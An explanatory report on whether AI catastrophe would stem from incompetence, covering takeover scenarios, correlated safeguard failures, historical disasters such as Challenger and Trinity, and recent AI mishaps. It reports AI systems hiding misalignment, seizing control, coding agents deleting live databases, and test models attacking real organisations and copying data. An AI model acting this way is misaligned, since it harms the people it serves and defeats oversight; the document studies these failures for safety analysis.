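At the end of Karnofsky's story, AI systems run companies and then countries, sometimes through people they have bribed or threatened and sometimes by force. Humans may die out, or they may live on with no say in their future. Either outcome would be an existential catastrophe because nobody could reverse it.

Unlike an earthquake, a carelessly built AI system could resist people's efforts to repair the damage it caused. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* similarly argues that rebuilding a society that had lost all its technology would be hard, but probably easier than rebuilding one full of technology that kept misleading people.

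The post also counts a catastrophe as existential if it could plausibly kill 90 per cent of people. That would leave about 800 million survivors, roughly the world's population in 1750, so recovery would not obviously be impossible. The post argues that the survivors would be more vulnerable to other dangers, and that the world they rebuilt would be more likely to be much worse than today's than much better. These are reasons to fear a permanent loss, but they do not show that one would follow.

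Once people have lost control of an AI system, they can do little to correct the mistake. They would have to protect their means of recovery beforehand, for instance by keeping shutdown controls and power supplies out of the system's reach and maintaining essential skills themselves.

### Many small failures

Kasirzadeh called this kind of sudden catastrophe, usually caused by a superintelligence, "decisive". She contrasted it with an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which many AI systems do limited damage and no single failure is existential.

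Her example is set in 2040. False material made with AI has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and household devices give criminals an easy way into computer networks. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and citizens no longer trust them. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and distrust and propaganda hinder every attempt to restore order. Governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

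The attack is deliberate, so incompetence is only part of the cause of the catastrophe. But a healthier society might have survived the same attack, and this one was weak largely because of years of careless deployment and poor governance.

Kasirzadeh answered the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more tightly connected. She pointed out that COVID-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread across the world, but weaker evidence that the harm would be permanent, since most economies recovered.

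Preventing an accumulative catastrophe also requires a different competence, the ability to see how failures in separate sectors combine. A regulator who watched only banks or only power companies might see just a series of tolerable failures. Kasirzadeh proposed a network of bodies, each of which would monitor one sector and share its findings, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI.

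### Safeguards that fail together

So many things have to go wrong that a catastrophe may seem very unlikely. Whether it is depends on whether the failures are independent.

Suppose that a company relies on five safeguards: safety training, a test before release, limits on access, a monitoring system and an emergency shutdown. All the numbers here are invented. If each safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, the probability that all five fail is

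0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or once in 100,000 cases. Now suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance of a rushed schedule that ruins all five at once. Engineers skimp on the training, shorten the test, grant access early, ignore the monitor's alarms and never try out the shutdown. The probability of joint failure becomes

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.05

or about 5 per cent, which is 5,000 times as high. A sixth safeguard would barely help if the same schedule ruined it too. Halving the chance of a rushed schedule would halve the risk.

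The company might miss the problem if it checks its safeguards one at a time. Even if each safeguard's 10 per cent failure rate already includes failures caused by the rushed schedule, the chance that they fail together is still about 5 per cent. A forecaster could make the same mistake by multiplying separate probabilities for the steps in Karnofsky's story, because a company that skips tests is also more likely to grant access too soon.

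A single cause could make many AI systems fail at once. The LessWrong post describes a scenario in which a war or an earthquake puts many systems in unfamiliar conditions, and they all start to behave badly while their human supervisors are distracted or injured. A reader of *Alignment is not solved* (2026), an essay by the Anthropic researcher Jan Leike, raised a related worry about using AI systems to do safety research. Human scientists catch one another's errors partly because they make different ones, but copies of one model might all make the same error and then approve it when checking one another's work.

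Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes relying on several safeguards, which it compares to the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers look for signs of misalignment, return to an earlier stage of training if they find any, and repeat until the signs disappear. The strategy assumes that a model with no remaining signs is very likely to be aligned, and Anthropic acknowledged that this is uncertain. If the model has only learned to hide its misalignment, every safeguard that relies on visible signs could fail for the same reason.

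### How incompetent would people have to be?

The LessWrong post ranks five scenarios, starting with the one that humanity should be most embarrassed to die from:

1. Terrorists use a model to carry out an attack, because its developers did not stop it from helping them.
2. A model imitates an angry or villainous person and does something terrible. People had seen many harmless episodes of this kind and concluded that such models were no threat.
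3. People hand control to systems that they can judge only by short-term results. The post compares this to the failure to act on climate change.
4. A system pretends to share its developers' aims until it can no longer be stopped. This is less embarrassing, since it is usually reasonable to ask for strong evidence before taking costly precautions.
5. A system suddenly improves itself and overwhelms safeguards that had worked well.

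The first two would mean that people "weren't even trying", in the post's words. The post also gives a reason why even an obvious mistake might happen. If one person's error is enough for a catastrophe, the error has to be obvious to everyone who could make it in order to be avoided. If 1,000 people are each 99.9 per cent likely to avoid the error (again, these numbers are invented), the chance that at least one of them makes it is still about 63 per cent.

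Kendiukhov (2026), in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, argued that researchers neglect the most embarrassing scenarios, in which humanity defends itself badly. Well-known stories of AI takeover give the AI brilliant plans because they assume a fairly competent defence. Kendiukhov asked instead what a moderately superhuman AI could do to a very incompetent humanity. In the main example, AI systems that are slightly more capable than people, but can't improve themselves quickly, develop a "supervirus" with help from human sympathisers. The work is slow, and some of it appears on public blogs. Some people worry about it, but everyone with power is busy, unconvinced or taking part.

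In Kendiukhov's other, more ordinary examples, a ministry orders a laboratory to turn off its safety filters because they hurt industry, a company rejects a safety technique that would raise costs by 2 per cent, and officials play down the first deaths. Kendiukhov supports the argument with real mishaps at AI companies. These show that skilled organisations make basic errors, but not that a whole society would ignore a project to kill it.

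One commenter replied that low competence might not lead to extinction. AI research depends on chip factories, reliable software and much else, so a badly run world might wreck these first, halting AI development while many people were still alive. Carelessness makes a dangerous system more likely to get loose, but killing everyone is difficult, and somebody or something still has to do it. Kendiukhov's scenario therefore depends on incompetent people letting competent AI systems finish the virus.

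### Would smaller accidents teach caution?

Careless developers would probably cause many small accidents before a fatal one, and the small ones might frighten people into being careful. Another of Kendiukhov's commenters hoped for a near miss with severe damage for this reason. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who wrote that developers "can fail at it many times and still be OK". He thought progress had been smooth and that no new model would suddenly be powerful enough to defeat everyone.

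Small accidents may plausibly give warning of failures that are visible and grow gradually. They are less likely to give warning of a system that hides its aims, because such a system has good reason to avoid them. In the LessWrong post's fourth scenario, the world has fewer accidents than in the third and seems to be doing better until it is too late to act.

People can also draw the wrong lesson from an accident. If a chatbot threatens its users, developers may fix that behaviour and leave the model just as useful to terrorists. They may also decide that models are harmless because the threats came to nothing. In Karnofsky's story, people respond to accidents by training systems in a way that makes later accidents rarer without removing the danger.

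Even a clear warning might not slow a race. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the loss from a shared catastrophe cancels out of each laboratory's decision, so learning that the catastrophe would be worse does not change that decision. A laboratory that thinks its system is safer than its rival's may even speed up to finish first. The model predicts that a warning will help only if it is severe enough to change what laboratories stand to gain or lose, for example by leading governments to impose liability.

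People could prepare in advance to learn from a warning. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks which events would persuade which decision-makers, and suggests that researchers stage convincing failures under controlled conditions. A staged failure would kill no one, though sceptics could call it contrived, as they do in the LessWrong post.

### Would careful developers fail too?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that anyone who built a superintelligence with present methods would cause human extinction. If they are right, even careful developers using those methods would cause it, so carelessness is not the underlying cause of the risk.

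In a later essay, Yudkowsky argued that care might not be enough. NASA lost its $813 million Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapour had leaked during the 11-month flight. Its engineers understood the physics and had learned from earlier probes, but tests on Earth could not fully reproduce the conditions of the flight. Similarly, developers can safely test only AI systems too weak to kill everyone, then have to hope that the results hold for one that is strong enough. Yudkowsky compared this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion.

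Safety engineers normally start from a specification of what a machine should do, but *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* argues that nobody could write one for some AI systems. Nobody could have written one for the founder of Amazon in 1994, because the businesses he went on to create did not yet exist. An AI system that could do such work would be valuable because it could create things that do not yet exist, so its makers could not specify its correct behaviour in advance either.

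However, incompetence is still part of Yudkowsky's argument. He wrote that wise engineers know which projects are beyond them, and that nobody that wise would try to build a superintelligence with anything like present methods. In a 2022 post quoted in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), he also wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard".

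Other researchers think alignment is tractable. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected people to learn a lot from experiments before the first attempt that could be fatal. Marks thought AI systems might try to deceive people before they were good at it, and Carlsmith thought developers might catch a system attempting a takeover and study it. Readers collected these replies in the discussion under *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. Several pointed out that Yudkowsky does not deny that people can learn from weaker systems, but doubts that they will learn enough.

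Leike offered evidence that they are learning. His team has one AI system try to provoke a model into misbehaving, while another judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved greatly between May and November 2025, and fairly simple training reduced one serious kind of misbehaviour to almost nothing. Models sometimes recognise such tests, but his team estimated this explained little of the improvement. He thought researchers could build a model as good as they were at alignment research, check its work while they still understood it, and leave the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence to it.

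But Leike also wrote that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because they could read and understand what their models produced. Hubinger, who considered most current models fairly well aligned in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, agreed that overseeing systems smarter than humans would be the crucial test. The improvement in 2025 is therefore evidence that training can produce good behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about whether that behaviour would survive in a system people could no longer check.

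Yudkowsky's claim is difficult to test for the same reason, since an experiment that proved him right would kill the people who ran it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) complains in its title that the claim can't be falsified.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 75 per cent if developers make almost no effort to prevent it, and 7 per cent if governments cooperate and allow about ten years for safety work. If these personal judgements are right, greater effort could remove about nine-tenths of the risk, though much of that effort would have to come from governments. According to Transformer, Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, said that safe AI was possible but that companies would not achieve it without regulation.

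Karnofsky was more hopeful about a careless world than his story suggests. In *Success without dignity*, he saw a real chance of avoiding a takeover even if the research fields devoted to the danger hardly grew. If alignment turns out to be easy, developers could be reckless and still avoid a takeover.

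## Which disasters in other technologies are cited as examples?

No AI system has yet caused an existential catastrophe, so writers who warn of one often point to accidents with bombs, rockets, reactors and germs. The people responsible for these accidents missed a danger, overruled a warning, or ran systems too complicated for them to follow. Writers also often cite the physicists who tested an atomic bomb despite having worried that one might destroy the world, though that disaster never happened.

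### The bomb and the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues at a meeting in Berkeley, California, that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy from fusion might heat more air until the reaction spread around the world. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe what followed. Hans Bethe, later head of theory at the Los Alamos laboratory, estimated that such a chain reaction was very unlikely. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to another senior physicist, Arthur Compton, who recalled that they agreed that more experiments were needed. But when the Manhattan Project exploded its first bomb in the Trinity test in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

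Physicists could limit the danger without an exact measurement. In a 1946 report, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared how fast very hot air would lose energy as radiation with how fast fusion would supply it:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production

If the safety factor is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out. The report used deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they collided with enough energy. A LessWrong forum post on the report, *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, gives the lowest safety factor as 1.6. That value applies only at billions of degrees, and the bomb would have had to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature. The bomb's centre reached only millions of degrees. In the 1950s, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured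 the fusion rate and found it lower than the report had assumed.

Writers on AI often describe the test as a gamble with everyone's lives. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, used it in 2026 to warn that an arms race with China could lead to similarly excessive risks, and the LessWrong post is a reply to him. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, cite it as a case of researchers accepting a real chance of extinction. The physicists' report came out a year after the test, but Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, writes that the test went ahead despite the report's closing call for further work. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of Trinity, Konopinski had shown that the atmosphere could not ignite, and the physicist Enrico Fermi was joking when he took bets on the end of the world hours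 before the explosion.

The episode is better evidence of foresight than of recklessness, because someone raised an alarm and experts investigated it. But their calculation could cover only the reactions they had thought of, and the 1946 report acknowledged a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some other way. Experts on the same project also made large mistakes. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes how the chemist George Kistiakowsky watched the test from five miles away because he expected a yield of about 1 kiloton, but the bomb produced 18.6 kilotons.

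The project also had a deadline. General Leslie Groves, its military head, ordered the test for 16 July. With any delay, President Truman would have begun talks with Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam without knowing whether the bomb worked. If the calculation had been less reassuring, the physicists would have had to argue against that date.

Compton reportedly said later that he would have accepted at most about a three-in-a-million risk of global catastrophe. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced this figure, since the 1946 report contains no estimate of probability. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the risk Compton reportedly considered tolerable was equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths.

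### Dangers that people missed

On 1 March 1954, nine years after the Trinity test, American bomb designers tested a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands under the name Castle Bravo. Wellerstein (2014), in *Castle Bravo at 60*, explains that they expected a yield of 6 megatons but got 15 because they had misjudged the fuel. It contained two isotopes, or varieties, of lithium, and they had assumed that only one would react, but both did. This was the first American test of a bomb with this kind of fuel, so no earlier explosion had revealed the mistake.

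The wind then changed and carried radioactive fallout over inhabited islands. The authorities evacuated the islanders, many of whom suffered lasting damage to their health. The crew of a Japanese fishing boat also fell ill, and one of them later died, though it is still disputed whether the radiation or his medical treatment killed him.

The designers had not foreseen the extra yield, but the US Atomic Energy Commission already knew about fallout, having mapped it from Trinity in 1945 and from many tests in Nevada since 1951. But in the Marshall Islands, it generally mapped only the small amount that drifted upwind. A 10.4-megaton test in 1952 sent most of its fallout north over the open sea, and the commission measured what had gone south. The maps made the contamination look much more local than it was. On the legal ladder, the yield may have been a pure accident, but the poor monitoring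 looks more like negligence.

The Castle Bravo test resembles a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities more than a mechanical failure, because the bomb was more powerful than its makers intended.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite asbestos, lead in paint and petrol, the drug thalidomide, and CFCs, the chemicals in fridges and aerosol sprays that turned out to damage the ozone layer. Asbestos did its damage slowly and through the actions of many people. Manufacturers valued it for its strength and heat resistance, and researchers only later linked it to lung cancer and other diseases. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argued that a latent risk of this kind probably has to do its damage indirectly or after a delay, because people would notice and stop if it hurt them immediately.

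The comparison with asbestos therefore fits an AI product that slowly damages public debate or makes people dependent on it, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe, but not a sudden takeover.

### Warnings that managers overruled

On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning. Temperatures were forecast to be below freezing, and the engineers feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints might fail. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

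For years before the Challenger launch, engineers had seen hot gas erode the O-rings on shuttle flights and had openly recorded it. In a 1996 book, the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that the people who approved the launch were competent, sincerely believed it was safe, and had not knowingly put the schedule ahead of the astronauts' lives. Whenever a shuttle came home with damaged seals, they became more confident that it could fly with them. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

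Such confidence can rest on very little evidence. Shuttles had flown 24 times before *Challenger*'s last launch. If every flight had carried a 4 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been

0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38

or 38 per cent. A long run of successes could rule out a very dangerous shuttle, but not one that would destroy itself about once in every 25 flights.

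*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* identifies four mechanisms behind this kind of drift:

- *Production pressure*: the shuttle programme had fallen behind schedule, and managers came to expect engineers to prove that a launch was unsafe, when they should have asked for proof that it was safe.
- *False assurance from prior success*: people treat the absence of a disaster as proof of safety.
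- *Structural secrecy*: specialists work in separate departments and report through layers of managers, so a warning may never reach anyone who could act on it.
- *Erosion of independent oversight*: regulators come to rely on the companies they regulate. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. A congressional investigation found that the agency's managers had also overruled its engineers.

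Normalisation makes recklessness harder to distinguish from negligence. A manager who ignores a warning they think is probably right is reckless. But after years of similar warnings followed by safe flights, the same manager may no longer believe the risk is serious. Leaders then fail to see a danger that was once known within the organisation, although nobody has hidden the evidence.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the *Challenger* disaster to argue that disasters happen even without competition, since the space race had largely ended by 1986. They make the same point about the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, where a military research facility accidentally released anthrax spores in April 1979, killing at least 66 people. Investigators blamed a failure to follow procedure and poorly maintained safety systems. These cases show that an organisation can be careless without a close commercial rival.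 They are weaker evidence that disasters happen without outside pressure, because NASA was struggling to keep to its launch schedule and the Soviet laboratory was working for the armed forces during the Cold War.

### Accidents in complicated systems

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 resulted from a combination of problems rather than one dramatic mistake. A relief valve stuck open, and a maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown operators that another valve, in the emergency water supply, was closed. Other instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings. The operators had trained for the faults they expected, but not for this combination. They made important decisions based on a mistaken picture of the reactor, and part of its core melted.

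The accident prompted the sociologist Charles Perrow to write *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some systems will eventually fail, however careful their operators are, because they are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned, and tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can work out what is happening. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) explains that operators can understand the result when a component breaks in an ordinary accident, but cannot follow the events at all in a "normal accident".

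The same guide describes a dilemma for managers. If they give local teams more freedom, a fault in one team's work spreads less easily, but the organisation becomes more complex. If they centralise control, the organisation becomes simpler, but its parts depend on one another more tightly. A large organisation cannot do both, so on Perrow's theory it can never remove the dangers of both complexity and tight dependence.

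If the theory is right, more skilful operators would only have delayed the accident, so any incompetence lies with whoever decided to build such a system.

Perrow did not think every disaster was of this kind. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that in a later edition he discussed *Challenger*, the chemical leak at Bhopal and the explosion at Chernobyl. He blamed all three on serious management failures that the technology had not made inevitable. At Chernobyl, in April 1986, a poorly prepared night shift mishandled a safety test involving the cooling system. The core became unstable and exploded, contaminating large parts of Europe. Both the reactor's design and the test procedures were flawed. On Perrow's account, therefore, some of the disasters that writers on AI cite most often are evidence of incompetence rather than of unavoidable accidents.

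Even Three Mile Island can be read as either an unforeseen accident or a reckless one. A presidential commission blamed the way the nuclear industry and its regulator approached safety. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* adds that the staff had improvised workarounds for minor faults for years, and that these gradually became standard practice. The reactor's complexity confused the operators, and the workarounds help explain why they were so badly prepared.

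Whether an AI system could have a normal accident depends on how people use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) warns that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular system has to show which interactions would cause an accident. Thousands of AI agents trading with one another in fractions of a second would be tightly coupled, while a chatbot that drafts letters for a person to check is not tightly coupled to much. The flash crash of 2010 shows how a failure among trading agents might begin.

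### Organisations that rarely fail

Partly in response to Perrow, researchers including Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts asked how some organisations run dangerous technology for years with few accidents. Their examples of "high-reliability organisations" included aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. Staff at these organisations think constantly about what could go wrong. They report their own mistakes, investigate near misses as well as accidents, and rehearse their response to surprises.

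Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, applied this research to AI. He argued that when the risks are high, an AI system and the people who use it must work together as a single high-reliability organisation. On this view, an accident is often evidence of incompetence, because other organisations have handled comparable dangers without disaster.

The disagreement with Perrow is partly about what counts as success. An air traffic control centre that has one serious accident in 1,000 years would have a superb record. But suppose that ten AI laboratories each had a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing an accident that nobody could recover from. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one such accident would be

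1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

or 39 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that a standard that would be excellent for an airport could be far too low for a technology that might end humanity. Both theories could then be right: good practice can make accidents rare, and rare accidents still happen eventually.

High reliability also depends on practice. The crew of an aircraft carrier launches and recovers aircraft repeatedly, so it sees many small errors and can correct them. Developers of a new kind of AI system lack such experience with it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that AI companies adopt the habits of high-reliability organisations, but add that AI will need further precautions.

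### How well do the cases fit AI?

The comparison works best for the human causes of these disasters. AI companies also have deadlines, departments that do not share everything they know, and managers who can overrule a worried engineer. Developers largely write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing's staff certified Boeing's aircraft. Each time a company releases a model without a catastrophe, its staff find it harder to argue for stricter standards, even though the next model will be more capable.

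These similarities do not prove that AI companies are drifting towards disaster. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* acknowledges that safety researchers' resignations and revised safety policies are consistent with normalisation, but also with organisations learning in difficult conditions. It suggests looking at what prompts companies to change their safety policies. Changes that follow new safety findings would indicate learning, while loosening policies after a rival gets ahead would indicate that companies are normalising danger. Researchers could test this using the companies' published policies.

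The analogy is weaker on the scale of the harm, because none of these accidents came close to ending humanity. They show that skilled organisations make terrible mistakes, but not that such mistakes can be existential. However, nobody would have survived to record an accident that ended humanity, so the absence of one from history is little comfort. As Bostrom argued, people also could not learn from an existential accident as they did from these. An AI accident could also be harder to contain. Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, which limited the outbreak at Sverdlovsk, whereas anyone who obtained a leaked AI model could copy it and pass it on.

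Another difference, which Hendrycks and colleagues point out, is that nuclear engineers work from well-established theory and test their components to extremes, while AI developers cannot fully explain how their own systems work. If reactors fail despite this knowledge and testing, AI systems will probably fail more often.

Experts have also been overconfident about nuclear reactors, despite good theory. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) compares claims that a reactor will fail only once in a million years of operation with the record, which includes accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years. If the claims were right, the chance of at least one failure in that time would have been about 1.5 per cent. The scholars John Downer and M. V. Ramana argue that experts underestimate the risk because reactors normally fail for reasons nobody anticipated.

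However, a lack of understanding also makes the danger of AI less certain. Engineers knew how a reactor could melt down long before one did. Researchers still disagree about whether a trained AI system would try to take control and whether it could succeed, and rocket or reactor accidents cannot settle either question.

Physicists could show that a fire in the atmosphere would go out even if they assumed the worst about every collision between nitrogen nuclei. According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students have called for a comparable calculation of the chance that an advanced AI system would escape human control. But nobody knows of a law of nature that sets a similar upper limit on what an AI system might do. An AI system might also behave differently because someone is inspecting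 it, unlike an O-ring, which an engineer can take out and measure for damage.

AI developers know more about how organisations fail than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, and they employ large teams to work on safety. These advantages should make an accident less likely if managers listen to those teams, but they would also make it harder to excuse an accident if managers had ignored the teams.

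Writers choose these cases because they ended badly and investigators documented them thoroughly. The cases can show how pressure and false confidence lead to disaster, but not how often they do. To estimate that, researchers would also have to study launches, reactors and laboratories where people worked under the same pressure and nothing went wrong.

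## What do mishaps in AI development show?

AI development has already had mishaps. None came close to ending humanity, but they involve AI itself and some of the companies that lead its development, so they are relevant without an analogy to rockets or reactors. In several cases, the developers have explained in detail what they did wrong.

### A reversed reward

OpenAI researchers were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward when they reorganised some code. The model then received the highest reward for text that people would rate lowest.

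Reversing the reward usually produces gibberish. But the same bug also reversed a penalty meant to keep the model's writing close to ordinary language, and with both reversed, the model still wrote fluently. The researchers had told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The training finished before the researchers, who were asleep, noticed the problem.

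The mistake did not harm the public, because the model was an experiment. The researchers suggested letting any rater halt the training, just as Toyota's workers can pull a cord to stop the production line. The case shows that a trivial slip can give a system almost the opposite of its intended goal without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence about how companies treat products that millions of people use.

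### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI made a more consequential mistake in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, the model replied with sayings that celebrated hunger.

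OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. No test before release measured flattery, although staff had long discussed the danger and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results and released the update.

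OpenAI completed the release on a Friday. By Sunday, it had learned from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI called the release "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for flattery and to treat bad behaviour as grounds to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement.

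Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones OpenAI wanted. This made the model misaligned by the usual definition, but the company did not know that when it released the model. As with the *Challenger* launch, managers preferred reassuring evidence to a specialist's worry. But the rocket engineers had named the part they expected to fail, while OpenAI's testers had only a vague impression of a problem, so the release is better described as negligent than reckless.

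### Old instructions in a chatbot

Late on 7 July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI updated code for Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update unexpectedly brought back instructions that xAI had retired. The Decoder reported that these instructions told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements and led it to copy the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones. Grok published antisemitic messages, and the update was active for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

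*Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (KOST 103.5, 2025) includes an apology in which xAI thanked the X users who had helped to identify the abuse. The company removed the old code, reorganised the system and said it would publish Grok's new instructions. The fault lay outside the language model, so finding it required testing the finished chatbot rather than the model alone, and users ended up doing that testing.

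Five months earlier, an xAI employee had told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. X users discovered this because they could read Grok's instructions, but only after the change had reached the public. The company's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed the employee and said that "the system is working as it should", according to Fortune (2025).

It is hard to say how much of the July episode was a mistake. In its revised instructions, xAI still told Grok to assume that the media were biased and to trust its own "knowledge and values". The company clearly did not want the antisemitic posts, but by trying to make a chatbot that rejected conventional opinion, it may have made such an accident more likely.

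### An agent that deleted a live database

The people who use an AI system can also make mistakes. In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was reorganising the computer systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community he runs, with help from Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. They were using Terraform, a tool that compares a written description of servers and databases with a record of those that exist, then builds or deletes them until the two match. petermccannstrain's *Tools Give Models Hands* recounts that the agent could not find the record, so the live systems seemed not to exist. It ran a command that destroyed them, along with a database of nearly two million rows. Amazon's support staff found a usable copy, and Grigorev had his data back within about a day.

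The essay recommends judging every tool an agent can use by how much a wrong action could affect, how hard it would be to undo, and whether anyone would see it in time to stop it. Grigorev's setup did badly on all three. The agent's credentials covered everything, nobody saw the planned deletion before it ran, and recovery depended on a backup that happened to exist.

petermccannstrain insists that Grigorev was not careless. But Terraform can show its plan before it acts, so a cautious user could have required a person to approve any deletion. There had also been a warning: in July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit had deleted a customer's database. In April 2026, two months after Grigorev's loss, another agent destroyed the live database of a small company called PocketOS. Its access token could issue commands across the whole account, and the hosting service had not yet extended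 its delay on deletions to the route the agent used.

Three cases in nine months show that the mistake recurs, but they don't show how often. Many people may have given agents the same access without losing anything, and *Tools Give Models Hands* concedes that there is no industry-wide figure for losses.

### Hidden errors in training and testing

Some mistakes have no effect that the public would notice. Recent models write out their reasoning before they act, and safety researchers read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. If developers reward a model partly for its reasoning, it may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic accidentally made reasoning part of what it rewarded in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos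 Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. The same technical error had affected two earlier models and gone unnoticed. A separate, much smaller error had already exposed some of one model's reasoning to the reward process.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, suggested that an audit of 100 randomly chosen samples would probably have exposed the larger error. If 8 per cent of samples were faulty, the chance that all 100 would look normal is

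0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002

or about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples, so the same audit would have missed it about 99 per cent of the time. Redwood Research guessed that Anthropic could have built a fairly reliable check in a couple of weeks of one person's time, though it admitted that it was speculating about how the company works. An auditor would also have had to know that exposed reasoning was a problem, and a similar exposure in an earlier model seems to have come from confusion over whether Anthropic wanted to avoid it.

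No one has reported direct harm from this error, but it gave researchers less reason to trust what the models wrote about their own intentions. Redwood Research praised Anthropic for disclosing the error. It also noted that the company's safety assessment did not rely much on chains of thought, so the error may not be typical of Anthropic's work on matters it considered more important.

Another of Anthropic's mistakes did harm outsiders. The company tests whether its models can hack into computers, and an outside partner had built some of the test environments. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the environments connected to the internet. As is usual in such tests, the models also lacked the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to released versions.

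According to Anthropic, four models attacked real organisations while trying to complete their exercises. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied its users' data in bulk and deleted records.

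Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July 2026. The search missed some transcripts. In August, staff found a fourth incident while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and had agreed to investigate. That incident dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It has since tightened its monitoring, secured its test environments and set conditions for outside partners.

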